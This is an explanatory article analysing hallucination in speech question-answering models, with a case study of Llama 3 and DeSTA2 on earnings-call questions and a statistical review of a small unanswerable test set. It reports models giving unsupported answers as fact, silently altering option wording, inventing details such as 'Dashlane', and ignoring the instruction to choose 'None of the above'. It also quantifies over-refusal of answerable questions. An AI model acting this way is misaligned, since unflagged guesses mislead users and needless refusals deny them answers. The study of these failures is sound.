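# Hallucination in Spoken Question Answering: Guessed Answers, Altered Options and Tests with Unanswerable Questions

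## How models answer questions about speech, and what counts as a hallucination

Spoken question answering is the task of answering questions about a recording of speech, such as a meeting, a lecture or a voicemail. The question is usually written, sometimes with a list of possible answers. Speech-capable language models now do this task. They take a recording as input, answer in text or speech, and are built around a large language model like those used in chatbots.

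Models often answer a question about a recording even when the recording does not contain the answer. Here, a hallucination is a substantive answer that a model presents as fact without support in the recording. On multiple-choice questions, some models also produce an altered option, which pairs the letter of a listed option with wording that has a different meaning. The main way to measure hallucination is to ask questions that the recording cannot answer and count how often a model answers anyway. This count is easy to misread, because other faults produce similar wrong answers and because a model that refuses every question scores zero.

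### Two routes from sound to answer

Suppose a harbor loudspeaker plays this announcement: "The evening ferry to Arran will leave from pier four at six forty instead of six fifteen, because of a fault on the usual boat. Bicycles travel free." A passenger records it and asks a phone assistant what time the evening ferry leaves.

A cascaded assistant runs two programs in turn. First, a speech recognizer, often OpenAI's Whisper, transcribes the announcement. A text language model then receives the transcript and the question, but not the audio. It finds "six forty" in the transcript and answers.

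An end-to-end model has no transcript in between. In the design that *TS-OPD* (2026) describes as widely adopted, a speech encoder first turns the sound into a long series of vectors, each a list of numbers describing a short slice of audio. An adapter then shortens the series, by a factor of four in that system, and converts the vectors into the form in which the language model takes in words. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) calls the results "soft tokens": they occupy the places of words in the model's input without being any particular word. The language model receives them joined to the written question and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Simplified from the notation of Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, each step is

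next token = LM(A(E(recording)), question and answer so far)

where E is the encoder, A the adapter and LM the language model. The text model inside an end-to-end system, or at the end of a cascade, is its base language model.

Information can go missing at three points along these routes: recognition, encoding and answering.

Recognition is the weak point of a cascade. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, found a recognizer writing "Ontario" where the speaker had said "Monterey", after which the text model had only Ontario to work with. Even a perfect transcript drops the tone of voice, which is often what marks a remark as sarcastic. The usual measure of recognition is word error rate, which compares the recognizer's output with a reference transcript, the one that the dataset treats as correct:

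word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words in the reference transcript

Word error rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert any number of words. If the reference is "pier four" and the output is "here for the morning tour", two substitutions and three insertions over two reference words give a rate of 250%. If the reference is wrong, a correct output counts as an error. The measure also gives every word the same weight. *SpeechIQ* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sentence "I feel pain in the lower back". One recognizer returns "I feel like pain in the back" and another returns "I feel painting in the world back". Both make two errors over seven reference words, or 29%, but only the first output would be useful to a doctor.

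An end-to-end model can lose part of a recording during encoding. Nesterenko and colleagues fed 43-second and 90-second recordings to Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, and confirmed that its encoder took in exactly thirty seconds of each. If the ferry announcement had come forty seconds into a longer recording, the departure time would not have reached the language model. Finer losses occur deeper in the model. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, trained simple classifiers to identify acoustic properties from Qwen2-Audio's internal states and found that loudness stayed almost fully recoverable through the layers, while pitch became harder to recover.

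Even when the words arrive intact, the model may still go wrong at the answering stage. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, point out that a model adapted to speech does worse on spoken questions than its base language model does on the same questions in writing. They trace the gap to forgetting (training on speech erodes the text model's abilities) and to misalignment (the adapted model responds differently to spoken and written versions of the same sentence). Across the versions of one small model that they trained, the degree of misalignment accounted for about three quarters of the variation in performance on speech.

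Billa tested how much the two architectures differ in practice by comparing end-to-end models with cascades built on the same base language model, so any difference had to come from how they handled sound. When sorting news items by topic, the end-to-end model Ultravox and its matching cascade chose the same wrong label in 96% of the cases where both were wrong, and in 81% of these shared errors the words had been recognized correctly. Erasing the text-like information inside Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio reduced the accuracy of both to nearly zero, so end-to-end models seem to build something like a transcript before they answer. However, Qwen2-Audio agreed with its matching cascade much less than Ultravox did, and the news items were clean synthesized speech, which gives recognition few chances to fail.

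### Questions without an answer in the recording

A question is unanswerable if the recording does not establish its answer or if no substantive option on the list is right. Nesterenko and colleagues distinguish the first four causes in the table below. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026), a set of tests on sounds and music, includes a fifth that only multiple-choice questions can have. The examples all refer to the ferry announcement.

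| Cause | Question | Why the question fails |
|---|---|---|
| Entity never mentioned | When does the night bus leave? | The announcement contains no bus. |
| Attribute missing | How long does the ferry crossing take? | The ferry is there, the length of the crossing is not. |
| False premise | Why did the company cancel the evening ferry? | The ferry is late, not cancelled. |
| Off topic | Who painted the *Mona Lisa*? | The question has nothing to do with the announcement. |
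| Right option absent | Which pier does the ferry leave from: one, two, three or six? | The ferry leaves from pier four. |

Answerability depends on both the question and the recording. Any language model can name the painter of the *Mona Lisa*, but the question is unanswerable from a recording of a ferry announcement. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026), which deals with images and documents, also counts a question as unanswerable when the evidence supports several answers equally well. In speech, this would happen if the announcer named pier four and then pier five without saying that the second was a correction.

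Some causes are harder to spot than others. Nesterenko and colleagues consider missing attributes and false premises the most important, because the recording then shares enough words with the question to make an answer seem plausible. The idea comes from reading tests. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing set of questions about written paragraphs. They paid people to write questions that were on the paragraph's subject but that it could not answer, and for which it contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the question writer asked for the treaty's name. When systems wrongly answered such questions, they gave the plausible wrong answer about half the time, and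 so did people. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable by hand and found that 7 had an answer.

### Mishearing, bad inference and luck

A wrong answer about a recording need not be a hallucination, and a right one can be.

Suppose the recognizer writes "six fourteen" for "six forty", and the assistant tells the passenger that the ferry leaves at 6:14. Taken literally, the definition of hallucination covers this answer, since nothing in the recording supports it. But the language model's answer matched the transcript it received, so the fix is a better recognizer. Billa describes a real case in which a question mentioned a mountie at a subway. Both an end-to-end model and its matching cascade mistook "mountie" for "Amante" and, without the Canadian clue, chose New York over Toronto. An investigator can see the mishearing in the cascade's transcript,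 but an end-to-end model produces no transcript as it answers. It can be asked to transcribe the recording separately, but that second output may not match what the model relied on for its answer.

In a bad inference, the model recognizes the relevant words correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from them. For example, a model asked how late the ferry will be might answer "thirty-five minutes" because it subtracted the two times incorrectly, even though the recording contains the information needed to answer the question.

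A hallucinated answer can also be marked correct by luck. Suppose a ship's horn drowns out the pier number, and the passenger's question offers piers two, three, four and five. A model that picks at random will choose pier four a quarter of the time. Pier four is the keyed answer, the option that the answer key marks as correct, so the model gets a point even though nothing in its input supported the choice. Accuracy on ordinary questions therefore includes an unknown number of hallucinations that happened to match the key, which is the main reason for asking questions where every substantive answer is wrong.

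An answer can also be true without any guessing and still lack support. If the passenger asks which body of water the ferry crosses and the assistant replies "the Firth of Clyde", the reply is correct, because Arran lies there. But the announcement doesn't mention it, and the base language model supplied the fact from its training. The passenger may find this useful, but the same habit causes trouble when the model supplies the ferry's usual pier on a day when it leaves from another. A correct answer can also include an unsupported detail, as in "six forty, from pier four, beside the ticket office", where the ticket office is invented. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines hallucination by whether the evidence supports each claim, not by whether the answer is correct, and judges claims about the recording separately from claims about the wider world. A test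 that marks only the chosen letter cannot detect the invented ticket office.

### What "None of the above" asserts

Multiple-choice tests need a way for a model to decline to answer, usually an extra option, often (E), that reads "None of the above". Taken literally, the phrase means that all the other options are wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) uses it in this strict sense, giving the example of a question that asks for the chemical symbol for gold but doesn't list "Au". Someone who chooses "None of the above" there knows the answer and sees that it is missing.

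"Cannot be determined" is instead a claim about the evidence. If the horn drowns out the pier number, one of the listed piers may well be right, but the listener cannot tell. "None of the above" would then be unfounded, and false if the list includes pier four.

Kuan and Lee separate the two cases in part of their benchmark. For a recording of a barking dog with the options cat, bird, lion and frog, the right response is "None of the above". For questions adapted from an existing audio test so that the sound could not settle them, the benchmark offers the response "Unanswerable". Many tests merge the two into a single choice. For example, Wan and colleagues instructed models to pick (E), "None of the above", when the context lacked the necessary information. Merging them simplifies scoring but makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that interprets "None of the above" strictly may avoid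 it when the recording lacks the information needed to answer. If a model does choose it, the response doesn't show whether the model rejected the options or lacked the evidence to judge them.

### Abstention and its price

Choosing such an option, or saying that the recording does not provide the answer, is abstention. Abstention is correct when the question is unanswerable, but it is over-refusal when the recording does answer the question. The hallucination rate is the share of test items that receive a hallucinated answer. If a test counts only unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains has a hallucination rate of 0%, but it is useless because its over-refusal rate is 100%. A model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% and an over-refusal rate of 0%. Even a score that combines both kinds of question can make a model that always abstains look better than it is.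 About half the test questions in SQuAD 2.0 are unanswerable, and a program that always abstained would score 48.9 out of 100, compared with 66.3 for the best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested and 89.5 for people.

Real systems that are made to hallucinate less also refuse more questions they should answer. Nesterenko and colleagues asked Qwen2-Audio 100 questions about synthesized recordings, 40 of them unanswerable. With a plain prompt, it hallucinated on 37 of the 40 (92.5%) and refused 4 of the 60 answerable questions. They then told it to use only the audio and gave it a fixed sentence to reply with if the information was missing. Hallucinations fell to 7 of the 40 (17.5%), but the model now refused 37 of the 60 answerable questions (61.7%). Madhusudhan and colleagues found the same tradeoff with images. On exam questions with pictures, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working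 alone answered 60.7% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable ones. When a second agent checked each answer, correct answers fell to 38.2% and abstentions rose to 82.9%.

A model that abstains at random on 60% of all questions will hallucinate on 40% of the unanswerable ones and over-refuse on 60% of the answerable ones. The two rates add up to 100% for any random abstention rate, so only a lower sum is evidence that the model can distinguish the two kinds of question. Qwen2-Audio's rates add up to 99.2% under the plain prompt, which is no better than chance, and 79.2% under the instruction. Nesterenko and colleagues describe the instructed model as simply abstaining more, which is slightly too harsh, since it declined 33 of the 40 unanswerable questions (82.5%) but 61.7% of the answerable ones. The size of that difference is uncertain with so few questions,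 and the model still declined more than half of the questions it should have answered.

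## Case report: guessed answers and altered options in two models' outputs

Wan and colleagues found altered options while checking a score that seemed too high. Their test uses 200 recordings from company earnings calls, 200 from the European Parliament and 400 of medical speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three multiple-choice questions about each recording from its reference transcript, and the researchers added "None of the above" to the options. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer. They also asked the end-to-end models to transcribe the recordings. One of these, DeSTA2, had an average word error rate of 76.55%, or about three errors for every four words spoken, yet it answered 83.9% of the questions correctly. Qwen2-Audio had the same accuracy with a word error rate of 20.0%.

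DeSTA2's base language model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Llama 3), an open text model from Meta. Llama 3 also did better than expected in a cascade, where it answered 95.7% of the questions correctly from Whisper's transcripts, compared with 91.7% for a Qwen model of similar size and 87.3% for the larger Vicuna. Llama 3 may simply be better at understanding text. To find out, Wan and colleagues examined the raw answers of both Llama 3 and DeSTA2. They reported that the models guessed answers that speech recognition had not picked up and changed the options in the question, and they call both behaviours hallucination. An appendix shows two questions with all the sampled answers.

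### Two questions about an earnings call

In one recording of an earnings call, an analyst asks a company's executives about competition in what Whisper transcribes as "new markets like Nordics or Dash". The test question is "In which new markets is there a discussion about competitive landscape?" The options, none of which contains "Dash", are (A) Nordics and Spanish; (B) Nordics and Dutch, the keyed answer; (C) Dutch and French; and (D) Dutch and Italian.

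In the other recording, an executive explains a weak result. Whisper transcribes the reason as "the net, not Germany per se, but net was more exposed" to the hardest-hit sectors. The test question is "Which entity is mentioned as being more exposed in terms of mix of sectors?" The options are Germany, Nexi, France and Italy, with (B) Nexi marked correct in the answer key. Again, no option matches the transcript.

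Leaving out the explanations that accompany some of them, the answers were as follows.

| Sample | Markets question, Llama 3 | Markets question, DeSTA2 | Exposure question, Llama 3 | Exposure question, DeSTA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (B) Nordics | (B) Nordics and Dash | (B) Net | (B) Net |
| 2 | (A) Nordics and Dash | (B) Nordics and Dash | (B) Net | (B) Net |
| 3 | (A) Nordics and Dash | (B) Nordics and Dash | (B) Net | (B) Nexi |
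| 4 | (A) Nordics and Dash | (B) Nordics and Dash | (B) Net | (B) Net |
| 5 | (A) Nordics and Dash | (B) Nordics and Dash | (B) Net | (B) Net |

Nineteen of the twenty answers are altered options, although "(B) Nordics" might be an abbreviation. Llama 3 changed "(A) Nordics and Spanish" to "(A) Nordics and Dash", and DeSTA2 changed "(B) Nordics and Dutch" to "(B) Nordics and Dash". On the exposure question, "(B) Nexi" became "(B) Net" in nine answers out of ten.

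Guesses are harder to find. On the markets question, the word "Nordics" narrows the choice to (A) or (B), but nothing in the transcript favours either, so the letter is a guess. Llama 3 mostly guessed (A) and DeSTA2 always guessed (B), with the same wording after the letter. Only DeSTA2's single "(B) Nexi" looks entirely guessed, as the name does not occur in the transcribed passage.

The options printed in the appendix stop at (D). If the models also saw the added option (E), "None of the above", all twenty answers violated the prompt's instruction to choose (E) when the information was missing.

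### Scoring the letter, the text or both

The marks for these answers depend on which part of them counts.

| Model and question | Letter only | Text only | Letter and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, markets | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DeSTA2, markets | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama 3, exposure | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| DeSTA2, exposure | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

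The last two columns agree only because no answer here pairs the correct option's text with the wrong letter. An answer such as "(A) Nordics and Dutch" would earn a point for its text but not for letter and text together.

If the most frequent answer is scored, DeSTA2 gets both questions right by letter but wrong by text. Wan and colleagues probably compared only the letters, although they call their scoring an exact match, because their caption to the markets question describes DeSTA2's answers as correct. If so, answers with altered options contributed an unknown amount to the 83.9%.

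A more forgiving text comparison can instead count wrong choices as correct. Suppose a program matches each answer to the option with the most similar spelling. "Nordics and Dash" is three single-letter changes away from "Nordics and Dutch" and four from "Nordics and Spanish", so the program would mark as correct the four answers in which Llama 3 chose (A), the wrong letter.

Extracting the letter from a reply can also go wrong. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) gave 26 small text models, most of them from 2023 or earlier, questions with four fixed options and asked for a single letter. Six of the models mostly gave replies from which no choice could be read. Some replies listed every option without choosing one, and others carried on with new questions. Khatun and Brown extracted the letters with a script that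 searched for phrases such as "the answer is". They checked 1,809 of its decisions by hand and found 95% of them correct, compared with 66% when ChatGPT did the extracting. The script was wrong about 86 of the 1,081 replies it had marked as containing an answer (8%) and 7 of the 728 it had marked as containing none (1%).

Some evaluators ignore the written reply and take as the answer whichever of the four letters is most probable as the model's first token. This method always produces an answer, even when the model was about to write something else. Khatun and Brown found that the four letters together had a probability of practically zero for 17 of the 26 models. Llama 3's replies to the two earnings-call questions all begin with "Based on the context", so its first token was not a letter. The most probable letter at that point may not be the one it wrote later.

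Evaluators can also erase an altered option when they reformat a model's output. López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025), in *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, asked four audio models to return both the letter and the text of their choice. One of them, Kimi-Audio, returned only letters, so the researchers added the text themselves. This made the models comparable, but it also guaranteed that the text of Kimi-Audio's answers would match the options. Some of the researchers' tests search the reply for a pattern and others require the exact content, so an altered option could pass one test and fail another.

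### What the speakers said

The answer key may be wrong for both questions. The two passages closely match an earnings call that Nexi, an Italian payments company, held in November 2021. The analyst asks about "new markets like Nordics or DACH" in a transcript on Alpha Spread, an investment research site. DACH is a common business abbreviation for Germany, Austria and Switzerland. In Nexi's own transcript of the opening remarks, the executives also report growth in "DACH and Poland" (Nexi, 2021). "Dash" is therefore almost certainly Whisper's spelling of DACH, and "Dutch" looks like another mistranscription of the same word.

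The "net" in the other passage is probably Nets, a payments company that had recently joined the Nexi group. In Alpha Spread's version, the executive says "Nets, not Germany, but Nets was more exposed". The keyed answer, Nexi, could be defended because Nets belonged to the group, but on the same call Nexi's finance chief described the performance of Nexi and Nets separately.

These errors probably came from the reference transcript, because GPT-4o wrote the questions from it without hearing the audio. Earnings-22, the dataset Wan and colleagues took their earnings calls from, includes a call whose wording matches Nexi's. Part of that call's reference transcript is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and it contains similar mistakes. It has "lower end employees" where Alpha Spread has "lower-hanging fruits", and it gets the name Nets wrong at least once, with "the next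 kind of payout" where Alpha Spread has "the Nets kind of payout".

Wan and colleagues checked the questions by having GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, answer each one from the reference transcript, and they replaced any question that either model got wrong. This check catches questions that don't fit the transcript, but it can't catch errors in the transcript, because both models read the same text. The researchers later looked for faulty questions among those that most models had failed, and found 17 that were unanswerable. That search can also miss a faulty question when models alter the options, because an answer of "(B) Net" is marked correct if only the letter counts.

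If this reading of the call is right, the correct answer to both questions was (E), "None of the above". DeSTA2's "(B) Nexi" would then be the least accurate of the ten answers to the exposure question, although it is the only one of the twenty answers that earns a point under every scoring method. The nine answers that read "(B) Net" lose the point because of their text, which is one letter short of the company's real name.

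Faulty wording can also affect which letter a model picks. When López and colleagues reworded the wrong options in an audio test without changing their meaning, the accuracy of one model, Audio Flamingo 2, ranged from 27.1% to 63.0% across the versions. Llama 3 might not have favored (A) on the markets question if one of the options had read "Nordics and DACH".

### Hallucination or repair

Wan and colleagues call the altered options hallucinations, but the label fits badly if it means a substantive answer without support in the recording. The transcript contains "Nordics and Dash", and apart from the spelling, the analyst said the same thing. The answer is therefore faithful to the recording, but it attributes to option (A) or (B) words that the option does not contain.

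The altered options may be repairs. A person who heard "Net" and saw "Nexi" on the answer sheet might reasonably assume a misprint, choose (B) and write down what they had heard. A language model could plausibly do something similar, because it writes the letter before the wording and can copy from both the list of options and the transcript. Where the two conflict, it may take the letter from the list and the wording from the transcript. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why Llama 3 and DeSTA2 attached the same words to different letters. Repeating the questions with "Nordics and DACH" and "Nets" among the options would test it. If the models then copied the options word for word, repair would be the better description, but if they still changed them, the problem would lie in how they handle options generally.

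Even a reasonable repair to an option's wording can mislead if the answer doesn't include a note about the change, and none of the twenty answers does. A program that stores only the letter would record DeSTA2's answer to the markets question as "Nordics and Dutch", replacing the German-speaking countries with the Netherlands. A reader of the full answer would be closer to the truth but might think "Nordics and Dash" was one of the choices.

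The explanations attached to some answers come closer to hallucination. In one sample, DeSTA2 adds that "Dash" probably refers to Dashlane, a password manager company, though nothing in the recording supports this. In another, it suggests that "Dash" is a typo, which is nearly right. Both explanations accompany the same altered option, so counting altered options would not distinguish them.

### Why a poor transcriber can answer well

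Altered options explain at most part of DeSTA2's accuracy. The word error rate may account for more of the puzzle, because it measures how well a model transcribes when asked to, rather than how much of the speech reaches its language model.

DeSTA2's design makes this distinction important. In *DeSTA2*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) combined Whisper with Llama 3 and trained only a small adapter between them. The adapter passes on features of the sound, such as those that reveal emotion, but Llama 3 also receives Whisper's transcript as ordinary text. Wan and colleagues classify DeSTA2 as end-to-end, but it processes the words themselves much as a cascade does. It also contains exactly the same Llama 3 as the cascade they compared it with, so similar behaviour in the two is unsurprising.

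The training may also explain the poor transcriptions. Lu and colleagues trained the adapter to describe recordings in response to a single prompt, "What can you hear from the audio?" Wan and colleagues requested transcripts with the unfinished sentence "The transcription of the audio is", and a model trained to give descriptions might respond with one. If a recording contains only "The ferry leaves at six forty" and the model writes "The audio contains a woman's voice saying the ferry leaves at six forty", the seven added words produce a word error rate of 117%, even though every spoken word is correct. Wan and colleagues do not publish DeSTA2's transcripts, but they note that it sometimes gave meaningless responses to recordings that its underlying speech recognizer could handle.

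DeSTA2's answers show that it could reproduce speech much more accurately than its average suggests. In one explanation of "(B) Net", it quotes the executive's sentence. Compared with Whisper's 30-word version, the quotation omits four words and gets one wrong, a word error rate of 17%. This is only one sentence, and Whisper's version is not a perfect reference, but a model that had missed three quarters of the words could not have produced the quotation.

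The results for the separate datasets support the same conclusion. DeSTA2's word error rate was 31.3% on earnings calls and 80.0% on speeches from the European Parliament. For the average to reach 76.55% with every recording weighted equally, its rate on the medical recordings must have been close to 100%. Yet it answered 83.3% of the medical questions correctly. AnyGPT, another end-to-end model, had a lower word error rate on those recordings (46.4%) but answered only 17.3% of the questions correctly, slightly worse than picking one of five options at random. DeSTA2 evidently got information from something other than the transcripts it wrote. Most of it probably came from Whisper's text. Some could have come from clues in the questions, but only a run without the audio would show whether it did.

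DeSTA2's reported accuracy may be slightly too high. Weighting the three datasets by their number of recordings reproduces Qwen2-Audio's 83.9% but gives 81.6% for DeSTA2. The mismatch between transcription and accuracy remains with either figure.

People can also answer questions correctly about speech they transcribe poorly. Wan and colleagues asked ten people to transcribe three difficult recordings and answer questions about them. Their average word error rate was 53.67%, far higher than that of any model tested on the same recordings, but they answered 99.27% of the questions correctly. Accurate answers despite poor transcription are therefore not in themselves a sign of hallucination.

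The two published questions are also poorly suited to explaining the mismatch, because both come from earnings calls, where there was hardly any. DeSTA2's word error rate on those calls was 31.3%, only a little above the 27.8% of Whisper's large version. Wan and colleagues chose the questions by hand, both probably come from the same call, and the five answers to each are near copies of one another. They show that Llama 3 and DeSTA2 can alter options, but the count of 19 out of 20 can't be used to estimate how often they do. That would require comparing the wording of every answer with the options offered, and counting questions with correct answer keys separately from those with faulty ones.

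## A small unanswerable set built from questions that most models failed

To measure how often models guess, Wan and colleagues needed questions for which every substantive option was wrong. They found 17 among the questions they had already written. The Llama 3 cascade gave a substantive answer to 7 of them and DeSTA2 to 12. The researchers suggested that speech models may inherit hallucination from their base language models, which is plausible for DeSTA2, but 17 questions are too few to establish it. The way they selected the questions also probably makes most models appear to guess less often than they do.

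### From transcripts to test questions

The 800 recordings are the longest in each of the three collections, and each has three questions, for a total of 2,400. Wan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write a listening test with four options per question, and specified that the three wrong ones "should be similar and confusing in listening". They added option (E), "None of the above", afterwards, so it is never the keyed answer on the ordinary test.

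The tested models were nevertheless instructed to choose (E) if the context made it "confusing to select the correct answer" or if the information was lost. If the speech is hard to follow, a model can therefore follow the instructions and still choose (E) for a question that the recording answers.

Scoring only the most frequent of a model's five answers makes the result less dependent on a single random sample, but it can also hide guesses. If a model answers (E), (E), (A), (B) and (C), its most frequent answer is (E), even though it guessed three times.

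### How a transcript error makes a question unanswerable

Suppose the reference transcript of the ferry announcement has "six fourteen" where the speaker said "six forty". GPT-4o uses the transcript to write a question about when the ferry leaves, with the options 6:14, 6:04, 6:24 and 5:14. The answer key lists 6:14. GPT-4o and Gemini then check the question against the same faulty transcript, and both choose 6:14, so the question passes. None of the four options is 6:40, so a model that recognizes the spoken time correctly should choose (E), but the answer key counts that as an error.

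If GPT-4o instead includes 6:40 among the wrong options, which is quite likely because it was choosing times that sound alike, the recording does answer the question and only the answer key is wrong. Models that hear correctly will fail this question too, and only someone who listens to the recording can tell the two cases apart.

Such errors do occur in the collections that Wan and colleagues used. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found mistakes in the reference transcripts of Earnings-22 and VoxPopuli, the sources of the earnings calls and parliamentary speeches, and released corrected versions of both.

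### Finding the faulty questions

Checking all 2,400 questions against the audio would take a long time, so Wan and colleagues reviewed by hand only the 26 that at least half of the models had failed. They reasoned that a question most models fail is probably flawed. After listening to the speech and comparing it with the annotations, they confirmed 17 of the 26 as unanswerable, or 0.7% of the 2,400.

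The remaining flagged items may have been difficult questions with correct answer keys, or questions like the one with 6:40 among its options. The researchers describe the 26 flagged items as a share of the 800 recordings but count the 17 as questions, so one flagged recording could have supplied more than one question.

On the 17 questions, any answer other than (E) counts as a hallucination. This includes mishearings, as when a cascade chooses 6:14 because Whisper also wrote "six fourteen". It also includes altered options such as "(B) Net", even if the added word is close to what the speaker said.

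### Results for six systems

Wan and colleagues tested three cascades and three end-to-end models, in pairs that they treat as sharing a base language model. The only system not described above is SALMONN, an end-to-end model that they pair with Vicuna. The table adds a 95% Wilson interval to each count, a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with that count.

| Base model | System | Hallucinated answers | Rate | 95% interval |
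|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Cascade | 2 of 17 | 11.8% | 3% to 34% |
| Qwen | Qwen2-Audio | 4 of 17 | 23.5% | 10% to 47% |
| Llama 3 | Cascade | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 22% to 64% |
| Llama 3 | DeSTA2 | 12 of 17 | 70.6% | 47% to 87% |
| Vicuna | Cascade | 1 of 17 | 5.9% | 1% to 27% |
| Vicuna | SALMONN | 4 of 17 | 23.5% | 10% to 47% |

The rates are recalculated from the counts because some of the published percentages are wrong. For example, Wan and colleagues print 6.8% for 1 of 17 and 24.0% for 4 of 17.

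These are still the only published counts from the set. NVIDIA's *ACL-25 SpeechIQ Leaderboard* ranks 13 systems on the wider test and lists hallucination detection among its benefits, but it has no column for hallucination. All six systems in the table date from 2024 or earlier, so the counts don't show how the models of late 2026 would perform.

### What 17 questions can distinguish

The usual way to put an error bar on a percentage assumes a large sample. For 1 of 17 it gives a range from -5% to 17%, and a negative hallucination rate is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates to see how often such ranges contained the truth. Even with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained it 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals did much better. For k hallucinated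 answers to n questions, with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formula is

interval = [k + z²/2 ± z √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

For DeSTA2, with k = 12 and n = 17, this gives a possible hallucination rate of 47% to 87% on such questions. The range for the Llama 3 cascade is equally wide, and the two ranges overlap between 47% and 64%.

Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two systems differ, because both answered the same 17 questions. McNemar's test takes this into account by using only the questions on which one system hallucinated and the other did not. If the two were equally prone to hallucinate, each of these disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. Wan and colleagues do not publish the individual answers, but their totals limit the possible results. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if DeSTA2 hallucinated on the same 7 questions as the Llama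 3 cascade and on 5 others. The probability of all 5 disagreements going the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. If the two systems shared fewer errors, the probability would be higher. Whatever the individual answers were, the test therefore could not show a difference between DeSTA2 and its cascade at the usual 5% level.

The same calculation is even less conclusive for the other pairs, giving a probability of at best 25% for SALMONN against the Vicuna cascade and 50% for Qwen2-Audio against the Qwen cascade. All three end-to-end models hallucinated more often than their cascades, which is suggestive, but three differences would all be in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

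DeSTA2 probably hallucinates more than the other two end-to-end models on questions of this kind. It gave 12 hallucinated answers, while they gave 4 each. The probability of such a difference by chance is between 0.8% and 7.7%, depending on how the errors overlap. It is less certain that the Llama 3 cascade hallucinates more than the other cascades. The difference from Qwen cannot be significant at the 5% level, and the difference from Vicuna is significant only if the one question that Vicuna got wrong was also among the seven that Llama 3 got wrong.

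All these figures treat the 17 questions as independent. Some may be about the same recording or call, so one misheard name could cause several errors. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such clusters are too narrow, so the uncertainty may be larger than the table shows.

### Do speech models inherit hallucination?

Wan and colleagues suggest inheritance because Llama 3 has the highest count among the cascades and DeSTA2 has the highest among the end-to-end models. With three pairs, the two highest counts would fall in the same pair by chance a third of the time, so the case for inheritance depends more on what is known about how the models were built.

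That case is strong for DeSTA2. Lu and colleagues wanted to add an understanding of sound to Llama 3 without changing how it writes. They started with about 155 hours of speech and described each recording in text, combining the spoken words with up to eleven other attributes, such as the speaker's gender, accent and emotion. A description might read "How are you? (Gender: Female, Emotion: Happy)". They gave each description to Llama 3, asked what it could hear, and saved the reply.

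They then replaced the description with Whisper's transcript and 64 vectors from DeSTA2's adapter, and trained the adapter until the system reproduced the replies Llama 3 had written from the text descriptions. Because these replies were Llama 3's own, the adapter did not have to make it imitate another model's style. Training changed only the adapter's 22.3 million parameters, about 0.3% of the total.

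DeSTA2 therefore keeps any tendency Llama 3 has to guess from an incomplete transcript. Lu and colleagues describe DeSTA2's flexibility in following instructions as a "direct inheritance" from the text model. DeSTA2 chose (E) on 5 questions, compared with 10 for the cascade. Choosing (E) when information is missing is also a matter of following instructions, so if DeSTA2 had simply inherited this behavior, it should have chosen (E) about as often as Llama 3. If that gap is real, inheritance explains only part of DeSTA2's count.

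The adapter could account for the rest. DeSTA2 was trained only to describe what it could hear, which is possible for every recording. It was not trained to recognize when something was missing, and the 64 vectors may make Llama 3 more likely to give a description whatever the question.

A worse transcript is another possible cause. Lu and colleagues built DeSTA2 with Whisper-small, which has 244 million parameters, while the cascade used a version with about 1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues list DeSTA2 with the larger Whisper too, so it is unclear which version their copy contained. The prompts also differed. The cascade's prompt introduced "an English test" and supplied the transcript as context, while the prompt for end-to-end models referred to the audio.

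It is harder to argue that Qwen2-Audio inherited its willingness to choose (E) from its text model. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe starting with the text model Qwen-7B and training it in three stages, first on a large body of audio paired with text, then on selected examples of instructions and answers, and finally on pairs of answers that people had marked as good or bad. They report that the last stage improved factuality. Because the language model itself changed during this training, Qwen2-Audio's willingness to choose (E) could come from the later training as easily as from Qwen-7B.

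It is also unclear whether the Qwen pair shares a base model. Wan and colleagues label the cascade's language model "Qwen7B" in the hallucination results but use the newer Qwen2-7B in their main comparison. Billa likewise treated Qwen2-7B as the base of Qwen2-Audio, contrary to what Chu and colleagues report.

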